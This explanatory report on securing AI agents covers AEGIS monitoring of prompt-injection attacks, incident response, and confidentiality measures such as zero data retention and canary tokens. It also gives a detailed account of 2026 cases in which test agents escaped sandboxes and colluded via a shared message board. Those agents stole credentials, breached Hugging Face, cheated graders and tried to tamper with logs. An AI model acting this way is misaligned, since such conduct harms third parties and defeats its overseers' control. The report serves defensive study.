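1. A person writes the limits, picks a template, or has a language model derive them from the task description. AEGIS signs them and ties them to one job.
2. On each machine, small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel record which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, where it connects and which programs it starts.
3. Every second, a collector sends a signed summary to a central verifier.
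4. The verifier compares the summary with the limits. It also compares agents with each other and raises an alert if one reads a file that another has just written, since the two may be passing data secretly.
5. If there is a violation, AEGIS tells the cluster's scheduler to restrict or stop the job.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks. In the first three, the agent found hidden instructions in a shared data file, in a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent collected the data and another sent it out.

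On a real server, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after about half a second. The delay was mostly due to the test set-up, in which attacks started halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second reports, the delay rose to five seconds. Typically, between 50 and 519 bytes leaked before detection, which is enough for a password or an API key.

Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a controlled simulation to find out which parts of AEGIS mattered. Without a list of known injection phrases, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks. Adding the list let it catch the fourth, a compromised tool. Limits on file paths alone caught none. Among the alternatives they tried, network leak detection, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks, while analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

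These percentages are weak evidence of how many real attacks AEGIS would catch, because Li and colleagues wrote the attacks, the defences and the versions of the alternatives. When they removed any one of four detection methods, only the attack matching that method got through. This is good evidence that each method works as intended and catches something the others miss. But an attacker who had read the paper would try a fifth attack, or reword the hidden instructions so that they no longer matched the list.

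AEGIS raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an insurer whose agents take 100,000 actions a day could have thousands of false alarms a day.

The performance overhead looks manageable. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time. Opening and reading files took 24 to 28% longer in tests that did nothing else, but total overhead stayed below 5% in 14 of 16 simulated workloads.

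Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection AEGIS offers depends on how well its limits are set. A hijacked agent can leak a few kilobytes a day without violating them, as long as it stays within its allowance. AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised kernel, so it can't protect a machine that the attacker already controls.

### From an alert to a stopped job

An alert does nothing until some component acts on it. AEGIS has four levels of response:

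| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared files |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

The insurer could respond similarly. Suppose the host records the script for claim 4417 trying to connect to the inference server's control address. No legitimate invoice calculation does this, so the policy decision point can treat the attempt as severe without waiting for a person. The sandbox's proxy closes the connections, the harness stops making tool calls, and the host suspends the script. The authorisation server then withdraws the agent's credentials. Finally, an analyst finds out what the agent had already done and decides whether to end the job permanently.

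Weaker signals should trigger milder responses. If a classifier raises a hundred false alerts for every true one, the gateway might slow the caller down or ask for a second login factor, but it shouldn't revoke anything automatically. Otherwise an attacker could shut down the claims department by sending PDFs that trigger alerts. The response can also depend on the caller's history. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra refuses a wider range of risky hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI also warns that its monitoring will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

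An organisation that uses a provider's monitoring has to check what it covers. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that automatic stopping works only for Responses API requests that preserve the conversation in certain ways. Other Responses API requests produce alerts but don't trigger a stop, and the system doesn't cover the Chat Completions API. OpenAI sorts the alerts into possible unintended data transfers, data access and destructive activity. An alert can record that OpenAI has registered a block, but this doesn't confirm that the model stopped.

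When the customer's software receives the error for a blocked conversation, OpenAI wants the software to stop taking actions, avoid retrying automatically, save its records and ask the person responsible to review any changes. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

Deciding what to do usually takes longer than stopping the job. In its research systems, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for stopping research jobs, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

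An hour is quick enough to catch someone who is copying a model over several weeks, but an agent could send out the insurer's whole claims database in that time. For fast or irreversible actions such as payments, deletions and large uploads, the insurer needs controls that block the action before it happens.

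## What the 2026 containment failures show about sandboxes

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real systems outside their tests. These cases support the claim that ad hoc sandboxes are fragile, but the best-documented case, OpenAI's, fits it less well because the sandbox had many features of an engineered one.

### One package service for many sandboxes

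The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, played a smaller part.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says each run had its own container and separate controls governed the network. The runs had no direct internet access. To install software, they used Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could fetch packages from the internet.

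This is the same arrangement as the insurer's package proxy, with two extra weaknesses. Agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used the same service and could store files on it as well as download them, and many logged in with the same credential.

The trouble began in May, during training rather than a hacking test. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through the package service instead, but failed and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file deliberately left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the package service as a message board. They could do this without breaking anything because the shared credential let them write files.

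By 26 May, some agents were also using the package service's internet connection, partly because of tips on the message board. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

### The alert that didn't stop the run

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in the package service to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. The next day, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

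The run continued for another week, until heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flawed function. But the leaders of the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

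On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt because they were outside that machine. They did not stop the agent from then getting out indirectly, by exploiting a different flaw in the package service.

Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July.

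### From one worker to several clusters

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents got deep into the company's production systems:

1. An agent used a stolen account to upload a malicious dataset, which a production worker (a program that processes users' datasets) then opened.
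2. The dataset made the worker reveal its own settings, including credentials for production systems. A later dataset made a worker run the agent's commands.
3. From a worker, an agent got into a more privileged program on the same machine and then took control of the whole machine.
4. The worker's service account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. This gave the agent a list of about 54 destinations and an administrator's view of one cluster. Other agents started programs of their own in two connected clusters.
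5. Secrets stored in the clusters gave access to databases, cloud accounts, staff messaging and the company's private network. Agents connected an outside machine to that network and downloaded four private code repositories.

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters. They ran code on 41 workers in all.

A program that opens strangers' files is always at some risk of being hijacked. Most of the damage here came from what the hijacked worker could do. It held a secret for managing clusters, which it shouldn't have needed to read datasets. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent had much less success after hijacking a worker. It obtained the machine's temporary credentials, but these only let it read details of that machine and its programs. The cluster refused its requests for wider lists and stored secrets.

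The last step shows how two controls can fail together. Reading the private code required both a key and access to the company's network. Hugging Face stored credentials for both in its clusters, so an attacker who could read those secrets could pass both checks. The network check would have added more protection if its credentials had been stored elsewhere.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had identified whose agents were responsible. The company had detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and looks for connections between them. After hosted models refused the material, the company used an open-weight model to reconstruct the agents' actions from more than 17,000 logged events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the company's later, fuller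 count of those actions by day. About 44% took place on Saturday 11 July, when the agents were spreading through the clusters.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It closed the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will start. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which seems wise because the attack peaked on a weekend.

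### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the package service's cloud identity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. They had regained access to the package service with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left where others could read it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

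OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and another about a week after it began. Responders followed the first alert to the right evaluation and even to the message board, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the breach. OpenAI also needed a rule that an agent found outside its limits must stop until somebody understands why.

### Failures at Anthropic, AISI and Meta

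In Anthropic's simpler case, Claude models were doing hacking exercises on machines that should have been offline, but a partner's configuration mistake had left the machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, and it disclosed a fourth in September. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

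The models had no barrier to defeat. This is the clearest example of an ad hoc sandbox among the 2026 cases, since people relied on isolation that evidently nobody had checked. A program that tried to open an outside web page before each run would have revealed the mistake in seconds.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agent internet access, so no network barrier failed when the agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project in July. Some tests need the internet, and for those the useful control is a limit on what the agent can do online. For example, it could read pages freely but need a person's approval to publish anything.

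CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. OpenAI has disclosed further cases of its own. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and OpenAI reported the incident to the authorities only in September. Another internal model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

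The table matches the main failed assumptions with controls that address them. It includes a second escape at OpenAI, in September.

| Case | Failed assumption | Control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A sandbox without an internet connection can't reach the internet | Packages downloaded in advance, and a second network barrier around any service that sandboxes share |
| OpenAI, July | Agents in separate sandboxes can't communicate | Shared services that agents can read from but not write to |
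| OpenAI, July | Many runs can safely share one credential | A short-lived identity for each run |
| OpenAI, July | Staff will stop a run if an alert shows that it is out of bounds | A pause by default until somebody explains the alert |
| OpenAI, July | Rebuilding a compromised service makes it safe to restart | A full account of the cause first, and new keys for everything the intruder could read |
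| Hugging Face | A worker that opens users' files can hold production credentials | A separate sandbox for each file, with no reusable secrets inside |
| Hugging Face | A place on the private network is good evidence of who is connecting | An identity check at each repository, with the keys stored separately |
| Anthropic | A machine described as isolated is offline | Forbidden connections attempted before every run |
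| AISI | An agent with internet access will keep to its task | Approval before the agent publishes or changes anything |
| OpenAI, September | The automatic stop will work when it is needed | Regular drills, and a stop that takes effect if any part of the system fails |

None of these controls is new, and most were in the standard zero-trust advice years before the incidents. The insurer could apply nearly all of them to its own package proxy. It should be especially wary of the first assumption, because it is easy to tick "no internet access" on a form without checking it.

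### The first repairs and the September escape

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required virtual-machine sandboxes for the affected research environment and initially denied all outgoing connections. It later removed the package service from that environment.

OpenAI's longer-term design has two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so an agent that breaks through the first still has to defeat the second. OpenAI has added controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The design also requires isolating, restricting or replacing any services that the sandboxes still need. OpenAI is adding tripwires to detect intruders and building a tool to stop all evaluations of a given type at once.

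To make these repairs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August, and many workloads stayed offline longer while engineers moved them to the new environments.

Another model still got out on 20 September. The research model, running in a restricted training environment, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. An alert followed within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, both much faster than in July. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

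The model doesn't seem to have done any damage outside the sandbox, so this escape was much less serious than July's. But it happened after OpenAI had spent two months closing indirect routes to the internet, which suggests that one round of repairs wasn't enough.

### Offline training and a central stop

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. When it resumed, it took the more drastic approach of building an offline training environment, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described in October. It then gave its strongest models a large computing budget to attack the new boundaries. These agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences again before it resumed frontier training.

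OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's current policy. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), lists the policy's four layers: alignment training, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring with a response. OpenAI concludes that, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security, it should train frontier models without live internet access. It admits that even several barriers aren't guaranteed to stop a more capable model, so it keeps using its models to attack the sandboxes and find weaknesses.

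OpenAI also introduced a central system, Control Room, for stopping runs. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains, a monitor stops a job by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Cached permissions can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

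In NIST's terms, the inference system has become a policy enforcement point for the agent's every step. This is a clever place for one because an agent with administrator control over its sandbox, or even the whole cluster around it, still can't decide what to do next without output from the model, which runs elsewhere. The agent also can't keep running by disabling Control Room, because that stops the output too. Research teams don't have to build their own off switches.

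Control Room would have limited the July incident, but only after somebody decided to use it. It also can't stop a program that an agent has already started on another company's machine. The program that agents installed on Hugging Face's workers kept checking for new commands. Cutting off the model would have stopped the commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the program.

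OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case like those in other safety-critical industries.

### What production safeguards might have caught

The July agents ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the product's system prompt and the "auto-review" model that checks risky actions before they happen. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations either.

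OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) argues that these safeguards would have made a large difference:

- With ChatGPT's production software and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold.
- The auto-review model would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.
- OpenAI's current monitoring of reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

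These results are encouraging for OpenAI's customers, but they all come from tests run after the incident. By then, OpenAI knew exactly what to look for and had used that knowledge to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor will usually perform well on an incident its developers have just studied. The technical report also calls the experiments on the system prompt and auto-review preliminary.

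Even a hundredfold reduction might leave too much risk in a system of this size. As a rough illustration, one-hundredth of the 1,200 agents on the message board is 12, which could have been enough, because a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

The claim about paging assumes that people would have acted on the page. On 27 June they had an alert and let the run continue. In September they acknowledged an alert within minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work. The estimate is useful evidence that a monitor could have spotted the problem, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have prevented it.

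OpenAI also found that its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is probably true but is little help in deciding how to run such a test, since a filter that blocks hacking would also block the evaluation. Anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities has to switch off some safeguards and needs a stronger sandbox to compensate.

### Were the sandboxes or the models at fault?

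The most pessimistic reading is that sandboxes can't hold models this capable. The October tests are the best evidence for this, because the agents escaped from virtual machines that OpenAI had hardened after two real incidents. In July, agents also adapted a recently published Linux kernel flaw to get from a container to its host machine.

Other barriers held, though. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection from a machine that an agent fully controlled. Agents also hijacked a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and gained full control inside the customer's container. Modal confirmed that its isolation was never compromised. The agents didn't need to break out of the container because the application had internet access, which they could use to attack Hugging Face. Limiting the application's connections to a short list of approved destinations might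 have helped, but a stronger container would have made no difference.

A second reading blames the way people built and ran these sandboxes. This fits Anthropic's case almost perfectly, but OpenAI's sandbox is harder to classify. OpenAI (2026) called it "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident in July, and later added that it had tested and validated the sandbox. The network limits were independent of the container and the monitoring raised an alert, so the sandbox doesn't fit the definition of ad hoc. But it failed two other items on the checklist for an engineered sandbox, because its agents shared a reusable credential and nobody had adequately restricted what the package service could do for them. OpenAI says the agents got through by chaining unknown flaws. This is a fair defence of the software, but a design is fragile if it depends on one complicated service having no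 unknown flaws, however good the rest of it is.

The third reading is that the models' conduct was the main fault. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised that they shouldn't. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on because of its goal. Another stopped over similar doubts but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. All these agents had much the same opportunities, so the sandbox can't explain why some attacked and others didn't.

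OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. Impossible tasks made it worse. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheat. This was pointless because OpenAI's internal scorer didn't run the check they were trying to fool. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

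In September, Anthropic reached a similar verdict on its own four cases. It judged that Claude had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and had pursued its tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide anything. The AISI case also fits this reading, since there was no barrier that could have failed.

The models' conduct explains why agents attacked anything, but an organisation can't rely on good conduct in a test meant partly to find out how a model behaves. Zero trust means assuming that something inside will turn hostile. By that standard, OpenAI's sandbox should have contained the agents whatever their motives, and the second reading best explains why it didn't. Every real escape described here used a shared service, an open connection or a configuration mistake that somebody could have removed beforehand. The October tests suggest that this may not remain true for the most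 capable models. A laboratory that trains such models should probably plan for its sandboxes to fail sometimes, and keep valuable credentials and live connections well away from them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was more concerned about secrecy. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. OpenAI's technical report gave many of those details, which other organisations can use to check their own package services.

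The insurer doesn't test models for hacking ability, and it can keep its provider's or its own safeguards switched on. The July incident is still relevant to ordinary office work, because the first agent to probe the package service in May was filling in a spreadsheet and began looking for a workaround when it couldn't open the files it needed. Claims files often have missing attachments, so the insurer should make it easy for its agent to report a missing invoice and stop. It should also test what the agent does when it can't finish the job.

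## Whether monitoring can be reconciled with confidentiality

The insurer can't detect that its agent is following hidden instructions unless it lets a monitor read the claims file, which may contain a customer's bank details and medical history. The insurer already holds that file, so its own monitoring adds little risk if it protects the logs. The conflict is harder to resolve when another company runs the model, because that company may want to check for misuse in records that the insurer has promised to keep private.

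### Why providers want to look and customers want nobody to

A provider can't recognise a request for help with a weapon unless something reads it. A classifier can do this in a moment, and the provider can then delete the text, but an investigation requires keeping it for longer. An analyst needs the text to tell an attack from a false alarm and to clear a customer who was wrongly flagged. The provider may detect someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions only by comparing requests over several days or accounts. It will also struggle to train a better classifier if it never sees the attacks the current one missed.

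A hospital owes its patients confidentiality regardless of why its supplier inspects their data. A thief can also steal a stored copy of a record, or a court can demand it. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Taiwan's Executive Yuan, for example, bars its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, although they may use closed models on their own premises, depending on how the material is classified.

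Copies that a provider keeps for a sensible purpose can still leak. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing, which it says it was authorised to do. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for the private store that held them into a public code repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

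Monitoring conflicts less with confidentiality if a program scores each prompt in memory and then discards it. A hospital might accept that, but it has much more reason to refuse a log that the provider's staff can search for a month.

### What zero data retention promises

The usual commercial compromise is zero data retention (ZDR), in which the provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. The provider's servers still have access to the text, and its software can check it during processing. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different providers, describes its ZDR setting as routing prompts only to providers "that do not store your data".

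Promises of zero data retention (ZDR) have exceptions, partly because some features need storage to work. DigitalOcean keeps files that customers upload through its Files API until they delete them, so that service doesn't qualify for ZDR and doesn't comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Providers also keep data for safety. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy for developers let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and Anthropic's ZDR agreements still let it keep the results of its safety classifiers. OpenRouter won't delete its own activity logs on request. Its customers also have to choose the right setting, because opting out of training still allows providers that store prompts without training on them.

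A customer normally can't check any of this, because a server that secretly saves a prompt returns the same answer as one that doesn't, and the customer has no access to its disks. In NIST's terms, ZDR is a policy whose enforcement point the customer can't inspect. A contract helps only after a violation comes to light, as one did at Fireworks AI, which runs models for the note-taking company Notion. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks exposed some Notion AI chats. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), Notion disclosed that Fireworks had retained data despite a contractual commitment to ZDR.

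The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A request can pass through several routers before it reaches a model, and each of them can read the whole prompt and answer, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *Dragos Canary Study*. One reseller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. (McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software to keep secrets out of prompts.)

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

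The security company Dragos found a way to catch some violations from outside. Between July and November 2026, it sent nearly two million prompts containing canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Its chief research officer published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method:

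1. The researchers create a unique web link and a working key for an empty Amazon cloud account that logs every use.
2. They put these secrets into a single prompt, and record the model, the router and the privacy setting.
3. If anyone later opens the link or tries the key, that person or program must have seen the prompt or a copy. The log gives the time and the network address.
4. To map the route, the prompt also includes the address of an image on Dragos's server. Each system that fetches the image reveals itself. Slightly faulty requests help too, because each router wraps the error message from the one behind it.

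Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way. Several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

Dragos planted secrets in AI prompts and found that attackers were stealing prompts from at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred planted keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos believes the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If that is right, even a provider that stored nothing would have lost the prompts. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried zero-data-retention (ZDR) flags. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin,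 2026) adds that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one open marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest price, turned on logging and read the traffic. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into Dragos's test servers by hand. Dragos also found a routing service that sent some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

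A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". Fetching a link doesn't prove the laboratory stored the prompt, since a scanner could open links without saving the prompts. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

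MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published its own explanation on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's announcement. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR. MiniMax says that it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked, and that it has deleted the saved links and disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. Checking links is an ordinary security measure, but here it broke a confidentiality promise, probably unintentionally, because a private link can be as sensitive as a password.

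On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). An endpoint is one provider's entry point for a particular model, and it must pass validation to regain eligibility. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method to run the tests continually. It removed some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so the figure isn't a count of proven violations. No one has said whether the three providers it removed are the three that Dragos found breached. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

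Canaries can prove a violation but not compliance, because a provider that saved every prompt for years and never opened a link would pass the test. They take little effort, though, so the insurer can plant a fake key in a test claim every month and treat any use of it as an incident.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

A provider that keeps its zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise can still leak information to anyone watching the network. Chat services usually stream an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of each piece visible.

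In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation's topic. They collected traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to distinguish conversations about the legality of money laundering from unrelated ones. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how many of their alerts are correct. The researchers also estimated that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, a cautiously set classifier would find 5 to 20% of the target conversations for many models, with no false alarms.

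An internet provider or government could use this to find people asking about a banned subject, though not to read their words. It would need to see the traffic, choose the topic in advance and collect examples from the same model.

McDonald and Bar Or tried to defend against the attack by adding random padding to each piece, sending several tokens at once, and inserting dummy packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had adopted countermeasures by the time the work came out. OpenAI, for example, adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece. The insurer could also turn streaming off, so that an observer sees only roughly how long the whole answer is. Claims handlers would then have to wait a few seconds for a summary, which is probably acceptable.

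### Five ways to reduce the conflict

Each of the main remedies leaves the customer trusting somebody, and each leaves some misuse undetected.

| Remedy | What the customer must still trust | Misuse it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers inside attested hardware | The chip makers, the serving software and whoever audited it | Patterns across accounts, and attacks the classifier doesn't recognise |
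| Logs of metadata only | The provider's word that it keeps no text | Harmful requests that look normal in size, timing and frequency |
| Short retention with restricted review | The provider's staff, its access controls and its deletion | Campaigns that last longer than the retention period |
| Formally verified serving software | The hardware and the assumptions behind the proof | All misuse by users, unless the system also includes a classifier |
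| Self-hosting | Its own staff, the serving software and the model's publisher | Whatever the customer doesn't look for, or does on purpose |

Running classifiers inside attested hardware comes closest to reconciling monitoring with confidentiality. The insurer would encrypt the claim for the attested environment, the classifier would run there beside the model, and only its verdict would leave. The verdict has to be short, such as a choice among eight categories (three bits), because a classifier that could write a paragraph of explanation could copy the claim into it.

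Customers want to audit everything that reads their data, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier could practise evading it in private. The provider could publish the code that limits the classifier's verdict to three bits and keep the weights secret. Customers could then be fairly sure that the classifier leaks almost nothing about each request, without knowing how it decides. When it wrongly blocks a request, the customer could choose to show that exchange to the provider and appeal.

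This remedy depends heavily on the serving software. In November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference server, to run code on a machine at NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. Kang describes a similar incident at another provider, Phala, where an attacker could read requests even though the protected hardware worked as designed. Kang's group also audited six AI services built on such hardware and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, a service could pass verification while running a different model from the one the customer had approved.

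Logging only metadata is much simpler. The provider records who called, when, how many tokens they used and which tools an agent ran, but not the text. These logs can still reveal that a key was stolen, but they are almost no help in detecting a single dangerous question, because its metadata looks like that of any other question of the same length. *Whisper Leak* suggests that even metadata could reveal an answer's topic if it includes the size and timing of every piece of the answer, so a provider should keep only totals for each request.

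Short retention suits investigations better. The provider encrypts the text, deletes it after a fixed period, and lets analysts open only flagged exchanges, with a second person's approval and a record of each access. A thief who breaks in then gets weeks of data instead of years. But the customer can't see the deletion and has to trust that it happens, and short retention doesn't stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrive.

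The fourth remedy, formal verification, replaces part of that trust with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property in every run that the proof covers. Attestation alone leaves a gap, because software that passes it could still return the right answer and also write the prompt to an outside log. Kang presents two prototypes. Verity runs a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a proof that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns only through that customer's encrypted channel. This rules out a leak in which intermediate results left over from one customer's medical question affect the answer to another's. Bastion proves that an existing program, llama2.c, can't create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel.

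These proofs give more assurance than a written promise, but they cover only small systems. llama2.c is a compact program for running one family of older models, while vLLM and SGLang serve many users at once and change constantly. The proofs also concern only how the software handles data, so a user could still ask a verified system for help with a cyberattack.

A company that serves very capable models could combine several of these measures by running a classifier on every request inside attested hardware, keeping flagged exchanges for a short time under restricted review, and storing only totals for the rest. Hospitals could probably accept this if the contract stated clearly what triggers retention. However, the provider would miss some slow campaigns that never trigger the classifier. That is a considerable risk if the model could help someone build a weapon, so the provider might reasonably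 refuse zero data retention for some uses.

### Hugging Face's investigation on its own machines

Self-hosting avoids the dispute by removing the outside provider. The insurer would read its own logs under the rules that already govern its claims, but if it keeps running the model on rented GPUs, it still has to worry about the cloud company. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. A local program can also send data out if someone picks the wrong option. For example, Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computer, also has a cloud mode.

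In July, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first sent the attack records to leading hosted models. The work involved large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. With the model's help, the staff did in hours what would usually take days.

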